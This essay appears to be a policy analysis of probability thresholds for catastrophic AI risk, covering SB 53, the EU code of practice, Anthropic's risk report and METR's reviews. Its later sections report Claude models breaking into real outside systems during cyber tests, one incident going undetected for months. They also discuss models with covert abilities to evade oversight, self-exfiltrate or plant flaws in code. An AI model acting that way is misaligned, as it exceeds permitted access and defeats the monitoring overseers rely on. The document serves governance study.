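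Core damage does not always kill people. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, for example, caused no known deaths. An AI regulator could also set a bar for an intermediate event, such as a novice producing a working toxin with a model's help. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that such events are usually easier to estimate than deaths. But deciding what probability to allow for them is harder, because that depends on how often they lead to deaths.

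The aviation figure comes from a 1988 circular by the Federal Aviation Administration. Regulators had derived it from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million flight-hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 types of catastrophic failure and divided this rate equally among them, which gave each type a limit of one per billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) presents that limit as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and converts it to one in 114,155 plane-years, but the limit applies to only one type of failure. An aircraft with 100 types, each exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophic failure about once in 1,140 years of continuous flight.

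Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses two limits for a member of the public's yearly risk of death. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a risk above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in 1 million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The agency chose the limits by looking at risks that people already accept, such as death on the roads.

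The executive's limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths came from a study of the oil and chemical plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. The executive took the risk that society had been prepared to tolerate there and applied it to other major industrial sites. Unlike the American statutes, the limit does not cover serious injuries. It is still the closest existing equivalent to a probability bar for SB 53, and it would be demanding. The hypothetical model in the earlier risk calculation had a 1.19% yearly chance of an incident above the threshold, which is about 60 times the limit.

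A single limit treats 50 deaths and 50,000 the same, so risk analysts often lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. This would make the British limit 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths. The developer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people would then exceed it by a factor of ten.

Regulators disagree about how much risk of a large accident is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in 1 million, under British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, under Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations. Anyone who proposes using an existing figure for AI therefore also has to defend the choice of industry and country.

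The US Supreme Court has dealt with a risk standard that had no number. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Benzene case, the Court set aside an Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule that cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, said the agency first had to find that the old level posed a "significant" risk, which it had not done. He denied that this requirement was a "mathematical straitjacket" but gave two examples. A 1 in 1 billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water plainly would not be significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant.

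The agency has used a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working life as a guide ever since. It reissued the benzene limit in 1987, this time using health records from workers at rubber-film factories in Ohio to estimate that exposure at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers.

A judge could do the same for "material" in SB 53, giving examples at each end and leaving the middle for later cases. This would give developers limited guidance, because the Benzene examples are a factor of a million apart and the 1 in 10,000 hypothetical falls between them. The Benzene examples also concern the risk to one exposed person, whereas SB 53 concerns the chance that an incident happens. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a worker dies from benzene is not comparable to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nerve gas attack on a city.

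### Europe's self-set criteria

The European Union comes closer than the American states to requiring a bar, but it lets developers decide where to set it. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, on the grounds that these may pose "systemic risk". Providers can show that they meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, which the European Commission has confirmed is adequate for this purpose (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

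That chapter, which appears online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, goes further than SB 53. Signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. They must also "describe and justify" how they decide whether the risks are acceptable, and add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation and safeguards that fail. They may proceed with release only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise, they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until the risks are acceptable.

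The signatory makes that determination itself, using its own criteria, which need not include a probability. The code requires measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". Signatories may add risk estimates to these tiers but don't have to. An estimate can also be purely verbal, since the code gives "moderate" as an example. A signatory must take its estimate into account, but it could describe the probability as "unlikely", judge the model by capability tiers alone, and still follow the code.

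Its requirement to give reasons is stricter. Before release, the signatory must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. California's legislators dropped a similar requirement from SB 53.

Signatories fix their criteria in advance, but they can still change them just before a release. A signatory can update its framework and record the change in a log, which it sends to the AI Office within five business days. This rule deters late changes by making them visible to the regulator, but doesn't forbid them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates a further advantage of fixing criteria in advance when it says that a provider then cannot adjust its tolerance just before a release.

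The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No fine under these provisions was publicly known by early December.

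It is less clear what the office can do about an unconvincing answer. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office is enforcing against definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare between companies. She proposes a public taxonomy that would record the choices behind a safety claim, such as what a company means by "safe" and when it stops testing, but would not dictate them. The taxonomy would show that two companies had defined acceptable risk differently, but it would need to include a probability to show how much more risk one of them was accepting.

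### Proposals and the numbers in them

Researchers have spent more effort on how to formulate a probability bar for AI than on where to set it. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points, but they leave both numbers blank. To illustrate the risk a company might be accepting, they use a 0.01% increase in the chance that an attacker obtains a biological weapon, without saying whether that would be too much.

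Campos and colleagues, most of them from SaferAI, want a company to state its risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. Until severity is easier to quantify, they would accept a probability for a described scenario. Their example is "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If that limit covered the whole industry and the risk stayed at 10%, the chance of at least one such event in ten years would be 65%. The 10% figure illustrates the format, so it would be unfair to read it as a recommendation, but it is 500 times the British limit for accidents with 50 deaths.

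*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford group, proposes sorting models into tiers by risk. It reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, who favoured stating risk as an "X% chance of Y harm" where the data allow it. In the memo's example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. A model near a boundary would go into the higher tier unless the company could show that its estimate was accurate enough, and the buffer around the boundary would be larger for more dangerous tiers. For risks too uncertain to quantify, such as loss of control, the group would describe scenarios in advance, and a scenario that had only partly appeared would count as a lower tier.

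The three documents agree on much, but they are not independent, because Campos and Schuett each worked on two of them. All three say that governments should ultimately set the level. Campos and colleagues add that, until governments do, companies should consult the public, publish their own figure, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

### Whether a bar would restrain developers

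Consistency is one of the main arguments for a bar. With separate capability thresholds for biology and hacking, a company could accept ten times as much risk in one as in the other without noticing. If it measured both risks in a common unit, such as the yearly chance of more than 50 casualties, it would see the difference and could spend its safety budget where it reduces risk the most. Koessler and colleagues concede that companies could get this benefit from risk estimates alone, without setting a limit.

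Unlike an estimate, a limit commits a company to a maximum acceptable risk before it knows how risky its model is. A company that has spent billions of dollars training a model has a strong incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable, whatever it turns out to be. If it said in January that it would not accept a risk above 1 in 1,000, it will find it harder to accept 1 in 300 in June.

Critics reply that the pressure will shift to the estimate. Suppose an honest estimate is 1 in 300, calculated by multiplying five probabilities. If an analyst lowers each probability by a quarter, the estimate falls by a factor of about four, to roughly 1 in 1,260, and the model passes a limit of 1 in 1,000. No single change looks dishonest, because each is well within the range of expert disagreement.

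Aviation shows that this can happen even with good data and an experienced regulator. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly if the flight-control software on its 737 MAX activated by mistake. This optimistic assumption led the company to rate such an activation as "major", two steps below catastrophic, so the 1 in 1 billion standard did not apply and nobody had to falsify a probability. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

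Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each link in the chain to a different assessor, preferably an outsider, so that whoever estimates the chance of acquiring a pathogen, for example, doesn't know what the total will be. This would prevent the deliberate version of this trick better than the unconscious one, since the assessors might all be too optimistic. They also think a regulator may have to make its own estimates. The AI Office would struggle to do so for every model, because its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the office's AI safety unit.

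The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well enough to compare them with a limit. In the earlier calculation with five uncertain inputs, the true rate had a 90% chance of lying within a factor of about 12 of the central estimate. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a model's risk was below 1 in 10,000 a year, the developer would need a central estimate of about 1 in 120,000. Even that assumes the input errors are independent and the analyst has judged their size correctly. A stated limit would also bring back the false precision that capability thresholds avoid.

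SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* answers that nuclear risk estimates were also poor at first, and that producing them led to better ones because experts had to publish their methods and face criticism. The history supports this, but the process was slow. In 1978, a review group found that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. The commission did not adopt its safety goals until 1986. Nuclear engineers also had failure records for parts that stayed much the same for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace its model within months. AI estimates will probably improve with practice, but we have less reason to expect them to converge than we did with nuclear estimates.

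SaferAI's other argument, that companies already have unstated tolerances, is harder to answer. The post describes a reportedly common conversation in which one person objects that a set of safeguards leaves a threat that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% and finds that acceptable, since it would be hard to get much lower and inaction is risky too. They may disagree about whether a 5% chance of a million deaths is tolerable, which no evaluation can settle, but they appear to disagree about safeguards until the second person gives a figure. Concern about false precision is a good reason to publish a range with the estimate, but a weak reason for companies to keep their tolerances secret.

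Some opponents object instead that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has more uses than its maker could foresee or should answer for. This objection is weaker against a probability bar for the harms in SB 53, because the statute already limits them to large single incidents that happen in one of three listed ways. Koessler and colleagues recommend roughly the same scope.

A limit on harm also leaves out benefits. A model that helps criminals break into networks may also help defenders repair them, so blocking its release could leave the public less safe. Regulators can allow for this by setting a higher limit for more useful activities, as the maritime industry does with a risk-to-benefit ratio borrowed from aviation. But this method measures benefits by company revenue, and Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would reflect the value of benefits such as scientific discoveries.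 The Oxford group would eventually include benefits but thinks nobody can yet measure them well enough.

A bar can also weaken a developer's incentive to keep reducing risk. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a developer that has reached 1 in 12,000 has met its obligation, even if another week's work would halve the risk. Britain's middle band addresses this by requiring operators below the upper limit to take every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Critics call this rule vague and say it encourages harmful caution.

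### Using a bar to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They recommend that companies define a risk limit, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. The limit would be one of several considerations in both steps. If a risk estimate exceeded it, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or commission further tests, but it would not automatically cancel the release.

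The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly uses its safety goals mainly to judge whether plants in general need new requirements. It does not license a reactor merely because the reactor's estimated core damage frequency is below the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year.

The earlier invented attack shows what the method would involve. Ten attackers a year produce 0.006 incidents above the threshold without AI, and a new model would double that. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add no more than 1 in 5,000, or 0.0002 a year. The share of the added risk that safeguards must remove is then

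1 − 0.0002 / 0.006 ≈ 97%

According to Campos and colleagues, any two of the tolerance, the capability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. If the company's safeguards remove only 80% of the added risk, the model must not increase attackers' success by more than about 17%, and that limit becomes the capability threshold. If the company cannot achieve the safeguards its model requires, they say it must pause development until it can.

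The answer depends heavily on the number of attackers, which nobody knows. With one attacker a year instead of ten, safeguards would have to remove only 67% of the added risk, and with a hundred, 99.7%. A threshold increase of 17% is also far too small for current trials to detect, given that the 2025 laboratory study of 153 novices could not rule out a doubling.

For these reasons, developers cannot yet use a probability bar alone to decide whether to release a model, but the calculation is still worth doing. It turns "sufficiently minimise the risk" into a claim about safeguards that outsiders can question, and it shows that the number of attackers is the most important input. Police and intelligence agencies can estimate that number better than an AI company can. The Oxford group suggests that government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute could give developers this kind of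 information.

### The problem of units

A probability bar also needs a unit, and for AI every obvious choice has a serious flaw. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per model-year and 30 frontier models are in use. If each is exactly at its limit, the expected number of incidents a year is

30 × 1/10,000 = 0.003

That is about a 0.3% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year, or 3% over a decade, even though every developer has complied. Whether society should accept that risk is debatable, but under a per-model limit, the total risk depends on how many models companies release.

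A risk limit per model also depends on what counts as one model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are two forms of one model. If each had its own limit, a company could double its permitted risk by releasing one model under two names. A limit per company would prevent that, but it would allow a firm with a dozen models no more risk than a start-up with one.

The alternative is to cap the total risk and divide it among the models, as aviation regulators did with their 100 types of failure. A cap of 1 in 10,000 a year for all 30 models leaves each with 1 in 300,000. No one can estimate a model's risk nearly that accurately, and a 31st model would require all the others to become slightly safer. A regulator could give larger shares to more useful models, or let companies trade their shares, but would then have to decide how to treat newcomers. Still, starting from the total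 seems right because, as Caputo and colleagues point out, society is accepting the combined risk from all companies, even though most discussion concerns one company's procedures at a time.

Adding up the models' risks assumes that the risks are separate, which is roughly true for reactors but not for chatbots. Suppose 30 equally helpful models together raise the rate of incidents from 0.006 to 0.012 a year. If any one of them disappeared, attackers would use another and the rate would not change. Each model's marginal risk, measured against a world with the other 29, is therefore zero. All 30 would pass any limit on marginal risk, even though together they doubled the rate of incidents. Koessler and colleagues see a similar problem when a company counts its competitors' expected releases as part of the baseline, since each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others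 to.

A regulator could instead count every incident in which a model materially helped, which is closer to the wording of SB 53. But an attacker who consulted three models would appear in three companies' figures, so adding those figures together would overstate the total.

Aviation avoids some of these problems by counting flight-hours, so that an aircraft's permitted number of failures grows with its use. An equivalent for AI might be a limit per conversation or per hour of work by an agent. The limit would have to be very small. If a billion people each have 1,000 conversations a year with chatbots, that is a trillion conversations, and a 1-in-1-billion limit on the chance of catastrophe in each would permit 1,000 catastrophes a year. Conversations also vary far more in danger than flight-hours do, because nearly all the risk comes from a tiny number of users. A company could therefore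 make the limit easier to meet by attracting millions of harmless customers, without doing anything about the dangerous ones.

The period that the probability covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months because it suits the business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a one-year window could miss an attack that a model had already made possible. For models with downloadable weights, a lifetime limit makes more sense because the developer cannot withdraw them. If the risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 a year, a model that people used for 20 years would carry a total risk of about 1 in 500.

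A limit must also specify which kinds of attack it covers, and it should be stricter when it covers fewer. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in 1 million for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is almost the same total. SB 53 has three routes to catastrophe, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 on each would permit about three times as much risk as the same limit on all three combined.

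Mass casualties and billion-dollar damage may need different probability limits. Thefts above $1 billion have recently happened about once every three years without a frontier model carrying them out. If the limit covered the total risk of such a loss, that risk would be thousands of times above a limit of 1 in 10,000 before any model was released. A regulator would therefore have to limit either the risk of property damage that the model adds or how often the model materially contributes to such damage. Limiting the total risk is at least conceivable for biological attacks with mass casualties, which have almost no precedent.

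### Who could supply a number

State legislators could amend their acts to define "foreseeable and material", but the acts don't require them to consider doing so. California's Department of Technology reviews only the definitions of models and developers each year, so it has no mandate to recommend a meaning for the phrase.

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has broader powers because it can make rules and add reporting requirements. The act, as published by the New York State Senate, authorises rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", but it does not expressly let the office set a maximum level of risk or forbid a release.

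The reporting clause is probably broad enough for the office to require large developers to publish a probability estimate with its range, or to state the likelihood at which they treat a risk as material. Either requirement would reveal how much risk companies tolerate, but would not impose a limit. A rule that defined "material", for instance as any risk above 1 in 100,000 a year, would be more open to legal challenge. The office could say that it was implementing the act, but a developer could answer that legislators wrote "material" without giving a number, and that choosing one is a policy decision.

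If the AI office barred releases above a stated risk, a court would very likely strike down the rule. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules that a state health council had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on a bill. The court held that the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The case against the AI office would be stronger, because New York's legislators passed a ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk and then repealed it.

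From 1 January 2028, the office must publish a yearly report that includes any changes to the act it recommends. It could also use this report to propose a probability bar and ask for the power it lacks.

Standards bodies could also help set a probability bar. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises companies to define their risk tolerances, but Koessler and colleagues find that it gives little guidance on how. Developers' frameworks must already describe how they take national and international standards into account, and this would apply if NIST published a number. A developer could still choose a different figure and explain why. In Europe, the AI Office could issue guidance on what makes a signatory's criteria acceptable. The people who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter have recommended reviewing the code about every two years.

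A developer could also put a figure in its framework voluntarily, though SB 53 would then bind the company to it.

Proposals in Washington concern who should assess risk and who may stop a release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines federal legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That waiting period is the only figure among the proposal's main elements, so an official deciding whether to block a training run would still need some other basis for judging it too risky.

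The main provisions of the House and Senate drafts that would override state AI laws also set no probability bar, and the Senate draft's duty of care would again leave courts to decide what is reasonable. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would prohibit systems with listed traits. This capability threshold doesn't require a probability because it treats any system with those traits as too dangerous to build.

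## Who checks a developer's assessment, and what they have found

No law sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophic harm, so outsiders cannot check a developer's assessment against a legal limit. They can examine the evidence behind the assessment, as independent evaluators have begun to do at Anthropic and OpenAI. They can also check whether the company told the truth and followed its own framework, which is the responsibility of state attorneys general and, eventually, auditors in Illinois.

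### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on the models it had by 15 July. These included Model 2, an internal model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic did not plan to release. The report covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It does not list cyberattacks among its core threats, which Mowshowitz calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

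Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low". In February it had been "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By misalignment, Anthropic means processing inside a model that could affect its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The company divides it into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind,

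Risk = P × H × U

where P is the probability that the misalignment exists, H is the harm expected if it does, and U is the share of that harm that the company fails to prevent. The total is the sum of the three. This is expected harm, so even with numbers it would not give the chance of one incident with more than 50 casualties.

Anthropic argues for a low total through eight claims, which Anthropic states in words:

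| What the claim is about | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities to act against oversight without detection | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment limited to some contexts | Low |
| Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
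| Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| The analysis of possible threats | Sufficient |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Low |

None of the eight claims includes a probability, and readers can interpret the wording very differently. One reader might put "very unlikely" at 1% and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated at 80%, which leaves a 0.2% chance of unmitigated harm from pervasive misalignment. Another might choose 10% and 55%, which leaves 4.5%, more than 20 times as much. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent found the same problem in the 1950s when he asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in an estimate they had written together. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

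The words also hide how the arguments combine. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments that trained models to misbehave, the training process itself, and tests of the finished models. It thinks two of these make pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that, starting from even odds, "unlikely" evidence alone would bring the probability down to 10% and "somewhat unlikely" evidence to 30%. If the four were independent, their odds would multiply:

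1/9 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 1/9 = 1/441

That is a probability of about 0.2%. But if all four repeated the same information, the answer would be no better than 10%.

They do share an assumption, because most of the evidence consists of misbehaviour that Anthropic looked for and did not find. This is reassuring only if models cannot hide it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert abilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they do, and that the probability of pervasive misalignment would then be 10%. The overall probability is

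0.9 × 0.23% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1.2%

which is about five times the figure for independent evidence. Most of it comes from the case in which the shared assumption is wrong, so a reader needs to know how sure Anthropic is of that assumption, and "unlikely" is not much help.

Anthropic allowed for some of this by rating the risk "low" instead of "very low", which its claims alone would have supported, because it had become less certain. It was also less confident about automated research than in earlier reports. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it explained that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

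Mowshowitz accepts the overall rating but not all of the argument. He objects most convincingly to the claim that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate harm from pervasive misalignment it did not know about. If the company had missed the problem throughout training and testing, it would be badly placed to stop the harm. He also doubts that eight listed pathways, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or planting flaws in code, can represent every way things might go wrong. Anthropic had thought about how to block those eight, so its success with them is weak evidence that it could block a threat it had not imagined.

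Recent events support his doubts about detection. In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three such incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts that outside evaluators had requested. That attack took place in January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious in them.

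### What METR concluded

The outside evaluators were from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees help choose the company's directors, could also have requested an external review of the August report, but had not done so when it was published.

METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect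 a higher risk if there were one.

It is consistent to agree with a conclusion and reject much of the case for it. Suppose a reviewer starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and thinks that a company would write a reassuring report 90% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. After reading such a report, the reviewer should be

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 86%

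sure. If the company's methods were good enough to cut the 60% to 10%, the same report would justify 97%. The reviewer's best guess is "low" either way, but in the first case it comes mostly from what the reviewer already believed.

METR's reason for agreeing will also weaken as models improve, whereas a rating based on proven safeguards could still hold for a more capable model, at least for a while.

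Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they were judging the company's account of its evidence. The internal version contained examples, missing from the public one, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the redacted public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

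METR has been more critical when a company claimed more. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the risk from automated research was "very low", but in May METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. People who work with a model every day know a lot about it, but these employees also work for its developer and may overlook the same problems.

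By November, METR had seen much more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Two well-informed organisations had looked at the same models and could not settle whether they had crossed the threshold, even though capability thresholds are supposed to be testable.

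### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has since given METR better access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff had company computers, places to work, and almost as much access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. METR's position is somewhat weaker, because it is there by agreement, while a bank cannot end its examiners' access.

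OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR's October review | METR staff inside Anthropic | Assessors inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
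| Can the company veto publication? | Yes, but it did not | No | No |
| What the company may remove | Any part, but it removed nothing | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Delay | None stated | None stated | The company may request one |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. At OpenAI, much of what an assessor can find depends on the scope of its agreement. For example, an assessor allowed to examine only a model's reasoning could truthfully report finding no problems, yet miss a danger in how the company monitors its agents.

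A company that can't veto a report can still remove most of the evidence from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR describes much of that evidence as open to more than one interpretation.

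Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the danger, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy the methods that work, and researchers with no stake in an AI company could join the debate. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, since companies have an incentive to hire friendly ones.

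Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a serious reply to this objection. Details of how a company automates its research might well speed up its rivals, so publishing them could increase the risk that METR was assessing. The reply is weaker for evidence about monitoring failures, because knowing that a rival's monitoring does not work would not help a company train a better model, although it could help an intruder.

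### False statements, redactions and penalties

None of these reviewers has legal power over a developer. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a prohibited false statement.

The ban on false statements covers both catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. These rules apply wherever the company makes the statement, so they could cover a blog post or an interview as well as a transparency report.

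The exception for statements made in good faith covers only those that were also reasonable, including reasonable statements that later prove wrong. It does not cover an executive who sincerely says that a model is safe but has ignored the company's own test results, because the statement is unreasonable.

Anthropic disclosed in its report that it had not noticed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it retroactively revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, as ai.rud.is describes. If Anthropic had assured the public during those months that the classifiers were working, it could very probably show good faith. Whether the assurance was reasonable would depend on how often a careful company checks that its classifiers are switched on, and no court has yet had to decide that.

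Redactions make such cases harder for outsiders to discover. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document must keep the unredacted version for five years, so state investigators can compare it with what the company published if they have a reason to investigate.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about 18 hours' revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also relies on civil penalties. A court might count several violations in one episode, but the fine alone would not deter a company that expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from an early release. The company would probably worry more about its reputation, its customers, and what a lawsuit might reveal.

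### Whether a number is riskier than an adjective

Company lawyers have a reason to prefer "low" to "1 in 1,000". If a catastrophe happens, people will remember the number. The catastrophe would also be stronger evidence against the number than against "low", which is too vague to use in a calculation. A plaintiff's expert could tell a jury that the catastrophe was 100 times as likely if the true risk was 1 in 10 as if it was 1 in 1,000.

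This does not make the published figure unlawful. The defence depends on whether the statement was reasonable when the company made it, and events with a 1 in 1,000 chance sometimes happen. A developer that could show its method, inputs and range of uncertainty would have a fairly strong defence.

Describing a risk with an adjective such as "low" may not protect a developer from a claim that it misled people. Courts may well borrow the meaning of "material" from securities law, and if they also borrow its rules on opinions, two Supreme Court decisions would be useful. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), directors had urged shareholders to accept a "high" value for their shares. The Court held that such words can be misleading, because listeners reasonably assume that directors have facts to support them. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), it held that a sincere opinion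 is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Under that rule, a developer that called a risk "low" without mentioning that its own evaluators doubted the tests could be found to have misled people.

Publishing a number instead of an adjective matters most when a company's published verdict differs from its private view. Suppose its analysts estimate a 1 in 50 chance of disaster. If the company publishes 1 in 5,000, the contradiction is plain, but if it publishes "low", it can argue that 2% is low. Regulators have a good reason to want numbers, because publishing one leaves a dishonest company much more exposed than publishing an adjective would, and an honest company only a little more.

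A risk calculation can also hurt a company in court even if the company never publishes it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a case about a fire in a Ford Pinto that killed the driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger, internal documents on the cost of a safer fuel system helped the plaintiffs win punitive damages. A frontier developer that privately records an estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths has created the same kind of document. Publishing only a word such as "low" would not keep the estimate from a court. The developer could avoid this legal risk only by never making the estimate, and a law meant to encourage risk assessment should not reward developers for skipping it.

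### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require yearly independent audits. An early version of SB 53 would have required them in California from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. In Illinois, audits of a framework can have little to examine until 2028, when the state's framework requirement takes effect.

The auditor checks whether the company complied with its framework and does not give a second opinion on the risk. Suppose the framework commits the company to testing every new model on a cyber range, consulting three outside experts and having a committee approve the release. An auditor can find out whether the company did all three. If the committee then concluded that the risk was 1 in 10,000 when the evidence pointed to 1 in 100, the company would still have followed its framework. The auditor would have no legal standard for how accurate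 the estimate must be, and no limit for judging whether the risk was too high.

A framework can give the auditor more to check by committing the company to state a range with each estimate, or to use the least favourable credible test result. Ignoring bad evidence then becomes a breach that the auditor can report.

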